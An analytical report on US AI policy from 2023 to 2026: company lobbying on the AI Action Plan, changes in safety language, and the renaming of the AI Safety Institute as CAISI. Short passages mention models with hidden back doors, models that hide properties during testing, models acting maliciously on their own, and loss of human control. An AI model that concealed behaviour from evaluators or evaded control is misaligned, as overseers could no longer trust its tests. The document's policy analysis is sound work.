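OpenAI put preemption of state AI laws first among its proposals. Lehane cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year and warned that a patchwork of rules would slow innovation. He also argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Under the proposal, companies in the voluntary scheme would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". As an example of such rules, he cited SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from frontier models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) returned to this point in December, when Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws.

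Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models and for a national privacy law. On liability it went further than OpenAI. It proposed that responsibility for each step in an AI system's lifecycle should fall on whoever has the most control over that step, since a developer often can't see how a customer uses its model. Google added, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* gave the example of someone using a future Google model to create a new pathogen, and concluded that Google did not want to be responsible.

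The two parts of Google's position conflict. A developer controls a model's training, its tests before release and most of its built-in safeguards. If a model helps someone develop a pathogen because its developer skipped those tests, the rule about control would make the developer at least partly liable, but the exclusion would free it from liability.

On disclosure, Google accepted model cards and technical reports, which it called an industry norm, but opposed any mandate that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. In the short summary on its public blog, Google mentioned preemption but left out its liability and disclosure requests.

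In March, Anthropic urged the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to move them towards a common standard. This was weaker than its statement in Paris a month earlier that governments needed to enforce the transparency of safety plans. OpenAI's only request about disclosure was for the government to protect the information companies gave it.

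### One rival, many requests

Every company brought up China, but they drew different conclusions from it. They disagreed, for example, about the "AI diffusion rule", which Biden's Commerce Department had issued in January to control exports of advanced chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one, and Microsoft also wanted a larger top tier, according to Meyer. Google objected to "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits, including a review of the allowance that let buyers in second-tier countries order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence.

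OpenAI also cited competition with China in its argument about copyright. If Chinese developers could train on anything and American companies could not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer said it was absurd to suggest that America would lose immediately if its companies had to pay for data. It also noted that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known.

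Meta's submission mostly defended openly released models such as its own Llama. It called such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Meta had added an argument that suited the new White House better than those in its response a year earlier to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. That response recommended open models partly because they could help poorer countries, reduce inequality and advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (Meta, 2024).

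The government published the submissions on 24 April. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Meta also wanted more federal use of open models, an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, and an end to fragmented state rules. Microsoft asked for a better electricity grid, easier permits for data centres and access to publicly funded data, and supported laws against deepfake fraud. Amazon asked for energy, training, international standards and more AI in government. These summaries mention no request by Meta, Microsoft or Amazon about testing frontier models for severe risks, although all three belonged to the Forum, which made one. The comparisons by Meyer, PYMNTS and Platformer include no submission from xAI.

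Platformer also counted uses of the word "safety" in the companies' submissions. It found none in Meta's, one in OpenAI's, and only references to the AI Safety Institute in Anthropic's. The OpenAI count is too low, since the word appears three times, but the general pattern is right. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter because the company presented AI risks as national security issues. The author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.

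The Forum's reply, sent to the same office in the same week, complicates the pattern. It used "safety" eight times in fewer than 1,000 words, mostly in the phrase "public safety". The companies evidently did not think the word would get a request rejected. They may have preferred to leave it to the Forum, which was not also asking for contracts, permits and copyright protection.

### OpenAI in June 2023 and March 2025

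OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) is the clearest earlier document for comparison. It responded to an April 2023 request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for comment on how to hold AI developers accountable. It is dated 12 June, more than four months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

Most of the comment described OpenAI's own practices. The company published system cards, recruited outside experts to attack its models before release, ran automated tests for harmful content and banned some uses. It was also building tests for dangerous capabilities, which it considered increasingly important. It thought third-party assessments might become more valuable as models improved, but that it was still unclear who should do them and against what standard.

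OpenAI then turned to the law. "We support the development of registration and licensing requirements", it wrote, for future generations of the most capable models. The proposal had several parts:

- developers might have to disclose and register training runs that they expected to produce highly capable models, so that policymakers could see what was coming;
- they might need a licence to create a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe";
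- licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards;
- companies that supply computing power might also need licences, which would help with enforcement.

OpenAI compared the proposal with the regulation of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The first part of the proposal resembles the reporting duty that Biden later imposed, but the licence would have gone well beyond anything in his order.

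By March 2025, OpenAI no longer asked for registration, licensing, system cards or independent assessments. In 2023 it had treated voluntary commitments on testing and other matters as an interim step, with a role "even before new laws are fully implemented". Lehane now proposed voluntary cooperation as the federal arrangement itself and asked Washington to use it to block state legislation.

OpenAI's Lehane suggested using the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines and high-voltage transformers. Biden's order had relied on the same law for its reporting requirement.

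The companies' vocabulary changed along with their requests. The table gives approximate uses per 1,000 words, rounded to the nearest 0.5. The last row combines "China", "Chinese", "PRC" and "CCP".

| Word | June 2023 (about 2,250 words) | March 2025 (about 5,570 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 0.5 |
| Security | 1 | 7.5 |
| Risk | 7 | 2.5 |
| Freedom | 0 | 4 |
| China | 0 | 6.5 |

In 2023 OpenAI had used "safety" mainly for the testing and design of its own systems, and Lehane's 2025 letter has little on that subject under any name. Most of the letter's uses of "security" concern chip exports, the protection of data centres, federal purchasing rules and staff clearances, or are general appeals to national security. Only a handful refer to what a frontier model might help someone do. These uses do not suggest that OpenAI had followed the British government, which replaced "safety" with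 "security" when it renamed its institute.

The comparison is limited because the two administrations asked different questions. NTIA asked about accountability, which invited companies to describe tests and audits. OSTP asked how to sustain dominance and avoid burdens, and the executive order that Lehane quoted at the top of the letter already contained the phrase "national security". Some of the change in OpenAI's vocabulary therefore reflects the change in questions. The letter also covers exports, copyright, energy and procurement, which NTIA had not raised, and this lowers the rate for any word about testing.

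The difference in questions explains less about the requests. Anthropic answered the same notice and still raised the possibility of mandatory testing. OpenAI could have proposed registration as a national security measure, since the Commerce Department had defended Biden's reporting requirement on those grounds, but it instead asked for protection from state rules on the same subject.

OpenAI's position may have changed less than this comparison suggests, because its support for licensing in 2023 was tentative. Apart from its opening declaration of support, it wrote mostly about what "could be" appropriate, limited the idea to future models, and listed many open questions. Supporting a licence also commits a company to little when no legislature is close to creating one. By 2025 states were considering actual bills, and OpenAI may have been expressing a preference it already had. The documents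 are 21 months apart, so they can't show whether its position changed before or after Trump's return.

### The Action Plan and its reception

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home* describes it as advisory, and AGORA's database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to the government. Agencies would have to act before most of the plan had any effect.

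In the plan's first part, on deregulation, the White House defended revoking Executive Order 14110 by saying that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was an objection to what might have followed more than to what the order had required. The White House also directed agencies to look for federal rules that hindered AI, and called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations in case they rested on theories of liability that unduly burdened innovation.

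OpenAI and Google did not get preemption. The White House recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules interfered with its work. These recommendations put pressure on the states but offered much less than the legal protection Lehane had requested. The White House also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that were not unduly restrictive. Meta did better, because the White House left the choice between open and closed models to developers and promised a supportive environment for open ones.

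Some of the plan's proposals were for safety research. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it behaves badly) and robustness. Its stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan also included biosecurity measures, a wider effort to improve the science of evaluation, and a role for CAISI in testing frontier models. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on national security evaluations but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

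Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) called the plan the industry's "dream". The day after the plan's release, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise that began with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to an article excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM*. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, told the same reporter that the plan read like a wish list for Silicon Valley's big AI firms. But the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose members include Google, complained to Axios that the language of a related order on "woke" AI was ambiguous and that politics was "infecting" a technical discussion.

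In its own response, Anthropic praised the plans for energy, federal adoption, interpretability research and CAISI, and said many of them reflected its March submission. But it argued that leading developers should have to meet "basic and publicly-verifiable standards" for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including public reports on their safety tests, and said it "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic." It cited the extra protections against misuse for weapons that it had introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model as evidence that such work need not slow a company down.

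Anthropic wanted a single national standard and shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of overly prescriptive rules. But it called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument" and said it would keep opposing such measures if the federal government failed to act. OpenAI had asked Washington to block state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, whereas Anthropic wanted state law to remain available until a federal requirement was in place.

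Anthropic's other outstanding request was for export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing limits. Anthropic made the request in March, but by July the administration had reversed its policy and was allowing exports. Anthropic explained that the H20 is weak in raw computing power but has high memory bandwidth, which lets it generate text quickly. Newer reasoning models improve when they generate more text before answering, and no Chinese chip matched the H20 on bandwidth. Selling it to China would therefore ease a shortage that the controls were meant to create.

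Lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and OpenAI spent $620,000, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. Both totals were far above the previous year's. They don't separate spending on safety rules from spending on chips, energy or contracts.

### New words or smaller requests?

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI changed what it asked for, not just the reasons it gave. It went from supporting licences to asking for a voluntary scheme that would also protect it from state law, and kept only its willingness to let the government test its models. Its 2023 language was tentative, so the drop is smaller than it first looks. But even with every "security" changed back to "safety", Lehane's letter would include no registration, licence or required test.

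Meta's 2025 request is better described as a relabelled version of its earlier one. It still wanted freedom to release open models, but now supported this with an argument about China. We can infer little about Meta's safety work from that new argument.

Google is harder to judge. In 2025 it still accepted the testing and public reporting it had promised in the White House voluntary commitments, but the firmest parts of its submission were about what governments should not impose. It also complained that "for too long, AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Without a Google document that answers a question like NTIA's, there is no way to tell whether it had once been willing to accept more.

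There is even less evidence about Microsoft. While Executive Order 14110 was in force, Microsoft told NIST that it was "keen to support" the agency's work under the order, including through the consortium attached to the AI Safety Institute. Summaries of its 2025 submission focus on energy and data. Microsoft may have stopped raising testing, or left it to the Forum.

Of the companies, Anthropic came closest to keeping its requests the same and changing only the wording. It kept asking for an institute that tests models and for mandatory tests under some conditions, and it presented both as protection against China and biological weapons. It weakened its request on disclosure for a time, asking for enforcement in February but only encouragement in March. By July it was asking for binding standards again, in a statement that otherwise congratulated the White House.

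## Did companies speak less about safety to the public?

OpenAI used the word "safety" three times in its March 2025 letter to the White House. On its own website, it used "safe" and related words 322 times in the first seven months of that year. The website contains far more text than the letter, so the counts can't be compared as rates, but the website count indicates that OpenAI had not decided to avoid such words.

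### OpenAI's website, 2015 to July 2025

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website. It excluded footnotes and acknowledgements, grouped variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", and gave yearly totals. The data stop in July 2025, so the last two columns below assume that OpenAI continued at the same pace for the rest of the year.

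| Term | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to July | 2025 at an annual rate | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 384 | 687 | 322 | 552 | −20% |
| Risk | 203 | 386 | 199 | 341 | −12% |
| Policy | 92 | 122 | 57 | 98 | −20% |
| Alignment | 37 | 40 | 18 | 31 | −23% |
| Trustworthy | 32 | 51 | 24 | 41 | −19% |
| Governance | 33 | 18 | 5 | 9 | −52% |
| Responsible | 50 | 28 | 37 | 63 | +127% |

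On this projection, OpenAI's use of "safe" fell by a fifth from 2024 but was still 44% higher than in 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It was also more than eight times the 2022 figure of 64.

The projection may be too low because one large release can add many mentions, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, just after the data ends. To match its 2024 total, OpenAI needed 365 more mentions in the last five months of 2025, or 73 a month, compared with 46 a month through July.

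A rate per article or per thousand words would be a better measure, but Wilfley and colleagues do not give the number or length of articles for each year. Comparing "safe" with other terms in the table is a rough substitute. OpenAI's use of "safe" fell at the same rate as its use of "policy", a more general word, and it used "safe" about 5.6 times as often as "policy" in both years. If OpenAI had turned away from safety in particular, "safe" should have fallen faster. OpenAI may instead have published less text in those months, or less about rules and risks of any kind.

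The only article counts by year are for news posts that OpenAI tagged "Safety". There were 13 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 by mid-2025, so the company was on course to publish more in 2025 than in either earlier year. But OpenAI sometimes changes its tags after publication, so they partly reflect how it organises its archive today. For example, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from 2023, first had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and now has only "Safety".

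Word counts are also a poor guide to meaning. "Safe" jumped to 121 mentions in 2019 partly because OpenAI had released Safety Gym, a set of test environments. "Policy" peaked at 143 in 2017, when it was mostly a technical term for the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. Some mentions of safety in 2024 come from the name of the board's Safety and Security Committee. By mid-2025 phrases such as "safety testing" and "safety check" were common, which suggests that OpenAI was writing about procedures, but the counts don't show how well it carried them out.

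Annual totals also cannot show whether a change began with the revocation. The 2024 figure covers Biden's last full year in office, and a fall that began in November 2024 would look the same as one that began in late January 2025.

Wilfley and colleagues were mainly interested in the word "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 articles used it or a variant, and 11 of those used it just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, who had previously been Uber's "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer". The researchers argue that OpenAI replaced a wider discussion of justice and social harm with "safety", which they call ethics washing. Their evidence supports the claim about vocabulary better than the accusation of ethics washing, because they did not compare OpenAI's words with its conduct. But their argument is a good reason not to treat frequent use of "safety"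 as a sign of care.

### Anthropic's missing commitments

In late February 2025, the White House voluntary commitments disappeared from the web page where Anthropic tracked its promises. The removal was spotted by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to AI companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower, which it describes in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied on X that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance", and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

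Anthropic later restored the commitments. The version of the page updated on 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of pledges. An archived Anthropic PDF lists them in the same place, but its date is hard to explain. The PDF is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", which would put it three months before the deletion.

The page's contents are too recent for its November 2024 date. In the PDF, Anthropic calls the page its "Transparency Hub", a name it introduced on 27 February 2025, according to a list of the company's posts on the tracking site Plushcap. The page also mentions Anthropic's Economic Index, which launched on 10 February. The November date probably belongs to the page's predecessor. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* describes a "Voluntary Commitment Hub" with 72 promises from the previous 16 months, and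 November 2024 is 16 months after the White House commitments of July 2023. Anthropic seems to have rewritten the page without changing the date.

The PDF must therefore date from the end of February 2025 or later, and it most likely shows the page after Anthropic restored the commitments. The only other possibility is that it shows the page in the few days between the hub's launch and the deletion. Anthropic's citations also suggest a restoration. Below most descriptions of its practices, Anthropic names the pledges that the practice helps to fulfil. Its tests before release, its sharing of information about risks and its public reports all fall under the White House commitments, yet it cites them for none of these. Anthropic probably drafted the text when the commitments were not on the list and added them back afterwards. I infer this from the layout, and Anthropic could instead have removed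 the citations first and the list entry later.

The table compares the PDF with the August version and with the one that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026.

| | Archived PDF (probably spring 2025) | 28 August 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices that cite the 2023 White House commitments | None | None | None |
| Pledges cited for risk testing | G7 code of conduct and two Seoul pledges | The same | The same, plus the Trusted Tech Alliance |
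| US government tester | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISI |
| When Anthropic publishes a model or system card | With each new model | With each new model family | With each new model family |
| Examples of additions | – | Channels for staff to report safety concerns; a Trump White House pledge on AI education | A compliance framework for a California safety law; regular risk reports; a promise to cover electricity price rises caused by its data centres |

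The missing citations matter less than they might seem to, because Anthropic kept citing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one of the Seoul pledges. Those commitments repeat the White House ones. Anthropic also kept describing its research on discriminatory outputs in all three versions, although the deletion had prompted headlines about abandoned promises on bias.

The choice of pledges may have a practical reason. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports on how companies follow the G7 code. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published that April, Anthropic answered a question about risks by referring readers to this page. Nobody in Washington was collecting similar reports on the White House commitments. When the Biden administration announced those commitments in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023),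 it called them "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the next step had not come.

Clark's account is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic was combining several overlapping sets of promises into one page and could easily have lost an entry. Plushcap's *Introducing Anthropic's Transparency Hub* summarises the hub's purpose as a "unified framework" for different documentation requirements. But that does not explain why the 2023 commitments went missing while another set of Biden-era pledges, on sexual abuse images, stayed. If Anthropic had wanted to hide its ties to the previous administration, it would have made sense to remove both.

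A smaller edit may have had more practical effect. In the PDF, Anthropic promised a model card or an addendum "with each new model release". By August it promised one with each new model family, which may include several releases. This looks like a weaker promise about disclosure, but Anthropic may only have been fixing an inconsistency, since the PDF also said it published cards only for new families. The Midas Project's posts and the news coverage were about the missing list.

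### Changes at Google and OpenAI

Google made a more consequential edit on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. It removed the list of applications that it had ruled out in its AI Principles since 2018. The list covered weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. In its place, Google promised human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and international law.

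Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. This language was close to the administration's.

By the standard used for frontier safety policies, Google had changed the safety function of its principles as well as their framing. A weapons project that the old principles excluded outright could now go ahead if it passed an internal review. But the old list of exclusions had limited what Google would build and for whom, and did not affect how it tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

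The revocation is also not an obvious cause of Google's change. Frontier companies were already moving towards military work under Biden. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and published its approach to national security that October. Trump's return may have made Google more comfortable announcing the change, but commercial interest in defence contracts was enough to explain it.

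OpenAI's mission statement is a weaker example. In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI's non-profit parent said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" and added that it should be free of any need to make a financial return. In its return for 2024, filed in November 2025, it dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is almost the same as the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and that sentence did not include "safely" either. The removal of the phrase about financial return is probably more important, because OpenAI had just completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money from investors.

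In their frontier safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The edits described above did not change any rule about when a company must stop developing a model.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Clark published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, and compared it to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported.

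David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X on 14 October that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the firms they are meant to control. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that frustration with the company had been building for months.

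Vance had voiced the same suspicion in Paris about incumbents who ask for safety rules, but Sacks directed it at Anthropic by name. His evidence was weak. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills by March 2025, far more than one company could have caused. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, requires only the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so it does little to keep startups out of the market.

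A better version of his argument is that Anthropic already published a safety policy, so SB 53 required little new of it, while a large rival with a weaker policy might have to spend more to comply. But a company can gain from a rule and still be right that the public needs it, so the accusation of capture does not settle whether Clark's fears were reasonable.

Amodei answered on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He began by strongly agreeing with recent remarks by Vance, who had said that AI would probably do both good and harm and that the aim should be more of the good. He then listed what Anthropic and the administration had in common:

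- a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon to develop AI for national security;
- an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1;
- the use of Claude on classified networks;
- Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan and its support for expanding the energy supply.

He also defended Anthropic against claims that its models were politically biased, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He presented Anthropic as tougher on China than its competitors, saying it was the only frontier company to restrict sales of AI services to Chinese-controlled firms. He said the real risk to American leadership was selling advanced chips to China.

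Amodei still defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, saying that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, though he repeated that he would prefer a national standard. He also defended the company's opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. He said there were products Anthropic would not build and risks it would not take, even for money. He admitted that developers "are never fully in control" of what their models produce, but he was addressing political bias, not warning about dangerous systems.

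He said much less about those dangers than he had in Paris. His October statement includes none of the severe risks he had listed there, such as biological weapons and deceptive models. Both statements use the word "safety" once, so counting that word would not show the change.

The statement did not focus on catastrophic risk partly because Amodei was correcting what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies. Clark had also published his essay only days earlier, so the company had not gone silent on the subject. But the sequence of events shows the pressure on anyone in Clark's position. He described his fears in public, a senior White House adviser attacked the company for it, and within a week its chief executive was listing the ways Anthropic agreed with the president.

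The visible damage to Anthropic in October was political. Amodei could still point to its federal agreements, and he said that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so its talk about risk does not seem to have put customers off. The effect on other companies is harder to observe, because an executive at a rival firm who read Sacks's post and decided not to publish a similar essay would have left no trace.

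## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

The Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing body on 3 June 2025, when Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

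The institute's guidance and tests were voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit anyone. In the same statement, Lutnick promised to keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found his language "somewhat contradictory".

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the department planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name, though the final name dropped it. One of Axios' two sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. In March, Wired had already reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety" from the agreement that outside researchers sign to work with the institute, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

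### The new remit, task by task

The table compares Lutnick's six tasks with NSM-25 (Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024), Executive Order 14110 and the institute's own work.

| Task from June 2025 | Before the renaming | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks | Kept, with "security" as the stated subject |
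| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and for models acting maliciously on their own | Kept, with a shorter list of risks |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Published tests of American models | Added |
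| Look for back doors, other covert behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No comparable task | Added |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations | Coordination with other departments on testing guidelines | Kept |
| Resist burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards | Joint work with other countries' safety institutes | New purpose |

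CAISI stayed inside NIST, and its dealings with companies remained voluntary. Lutnick named it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing, the same role NSM-25 had given the institute seven months earlier. When NIST (2025) described the change to its advisory committee on 10 June, it mentioned this role and that CAISI remained in NIST, but not Lutnick's remarks about censorship.

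The purpose of the institute's international work changed most. In November 2024, the Commerce and State Departments had hosted the first meeting of a network of national safety institutes in San Francisco. CAISI's job abroad was now to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI remained in the network, which has since dropped "safety" from its name and continues to publish advice on how to measure AI systems.

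Lutnick narrowed the remit by telling CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention loss of human control, although NSM-25 had called for tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own. The words "such as" left room for other risks, but "demonstrable" made loss of control harder to include, because in mid-2025 an official could show a model helping with a cyberattack far more easily than one escaping its developer. CAISI still formally had the wider assignment, because Trump had not yet replaced NSM-25.

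Lutnick asked CAISI to look for covert, malicious behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems. The technical problem is much the same in American models. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Their argument concerns hidden objectives, but it applies equally to back doors, which are concealed triggers that make a model misbehave. CAISI can find a back door by testing a model's behaviour, but such testing can't show that none exists.

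### OpenAI's "front door"

In its March letter, OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department's single "front door" for AI companies also compare foreign models with American ones and check the foreign models for back doors. Less than three months later, Lutnick gave CAISI all of these jobs.

The likeness is close enough that influence is plausible, but there are other explanations. NSM-25 already included the single point of contact. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January had made Chinese models an obvious subject for any American testing body, and Anthropic had already tested R1. Google and Anthropic had also asked for federal testing, so several companies could have read the June statement as an answer to their own letters.

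Lutnick also gave a simpler reason at an awards ceremony on 27 May. Speaking about having someone check a model, he said, "You want a place to go," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

OpenAI did not get the most valuable parts of its proposal, such as classified intelligence and protection from state laws. Lutnick assigned CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations and offered companies no legal protection. The two public texts cannot show whether anyone at the department worked from OpenAI's letter, but internal drafts or correspondence could.

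### Assignments from the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan turned this remit into specific assignments in July. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts 17 for CAISI. NIST (2026), in slides for its advisory committee dated 27 March, counted more than 25 actions that named NIST as a whole, out of more than 90 in the plan. The assignments most relevant to frontier models were to:

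- develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI models;
- build national security evaluations and keep them up to date;
- test Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points;
- publish guidelines that federal agencies can use for their own evaluations;
- help write security standards for AI data centres.

The White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revision as future work.

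Another assignment concerned AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's reasoning that if AI systems fail, prudent planning can limit the damage to critical services. Raunak and Cihon, both NIST officials, were still "sketching the problem space", in the words of their subtitle, ten months after the plan appeared. Guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems followed later in 2026.

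The institute's description of itself changed more than its technical work when it became CAISI. The March slides listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, shaping an international environment that favours American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. These priorities resemble those of a trade and technology office, but later slides described tests of models' dual-use abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. They also described a taskforce, chaired by CAISI, that included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the energy, defence and homeland security departments.

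### Money, staff and directors

CAISI received this longer list of jobs without a larger budget. The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's initial budget in March 2024 at $10 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, also gives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would be around $80 million.

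Staff numbers are harder to establish. Axios reported that the institute "narrowly" avoided major cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, in early 2025. The government also left it out of the Paris summit during those months. After the renaming, CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised concerns about NIST's capacity. The Information Technology Industry Council, an industry association, asked Congress and the administration to give CAISI enough resources. By April 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, CAISI had six technical teams, including ones for cyber, agent security, and chemistry and biology. The Associated Press still called it "tiny" that November and mentioned further departures.

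The institute's leadership was less stable than its budget. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024 and left a year later. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department reversed the decision while he was still completing the paperwork. The Associated Press instead described it as a hiring followed by a firing within days.

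The job went to Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term who had since been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no public reason and expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head while remaining in that post, as ANSI (2026), the American standards association, noted in September. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

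In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) also provides for a study of whether CAISI needs more money or authority, and whether it should leave NIST and become a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

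### More companies sign

The number of frontier companies with testing agreements rose from two to five under the new name. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the revised terms reflected Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Meta and Amazon were not among the five.

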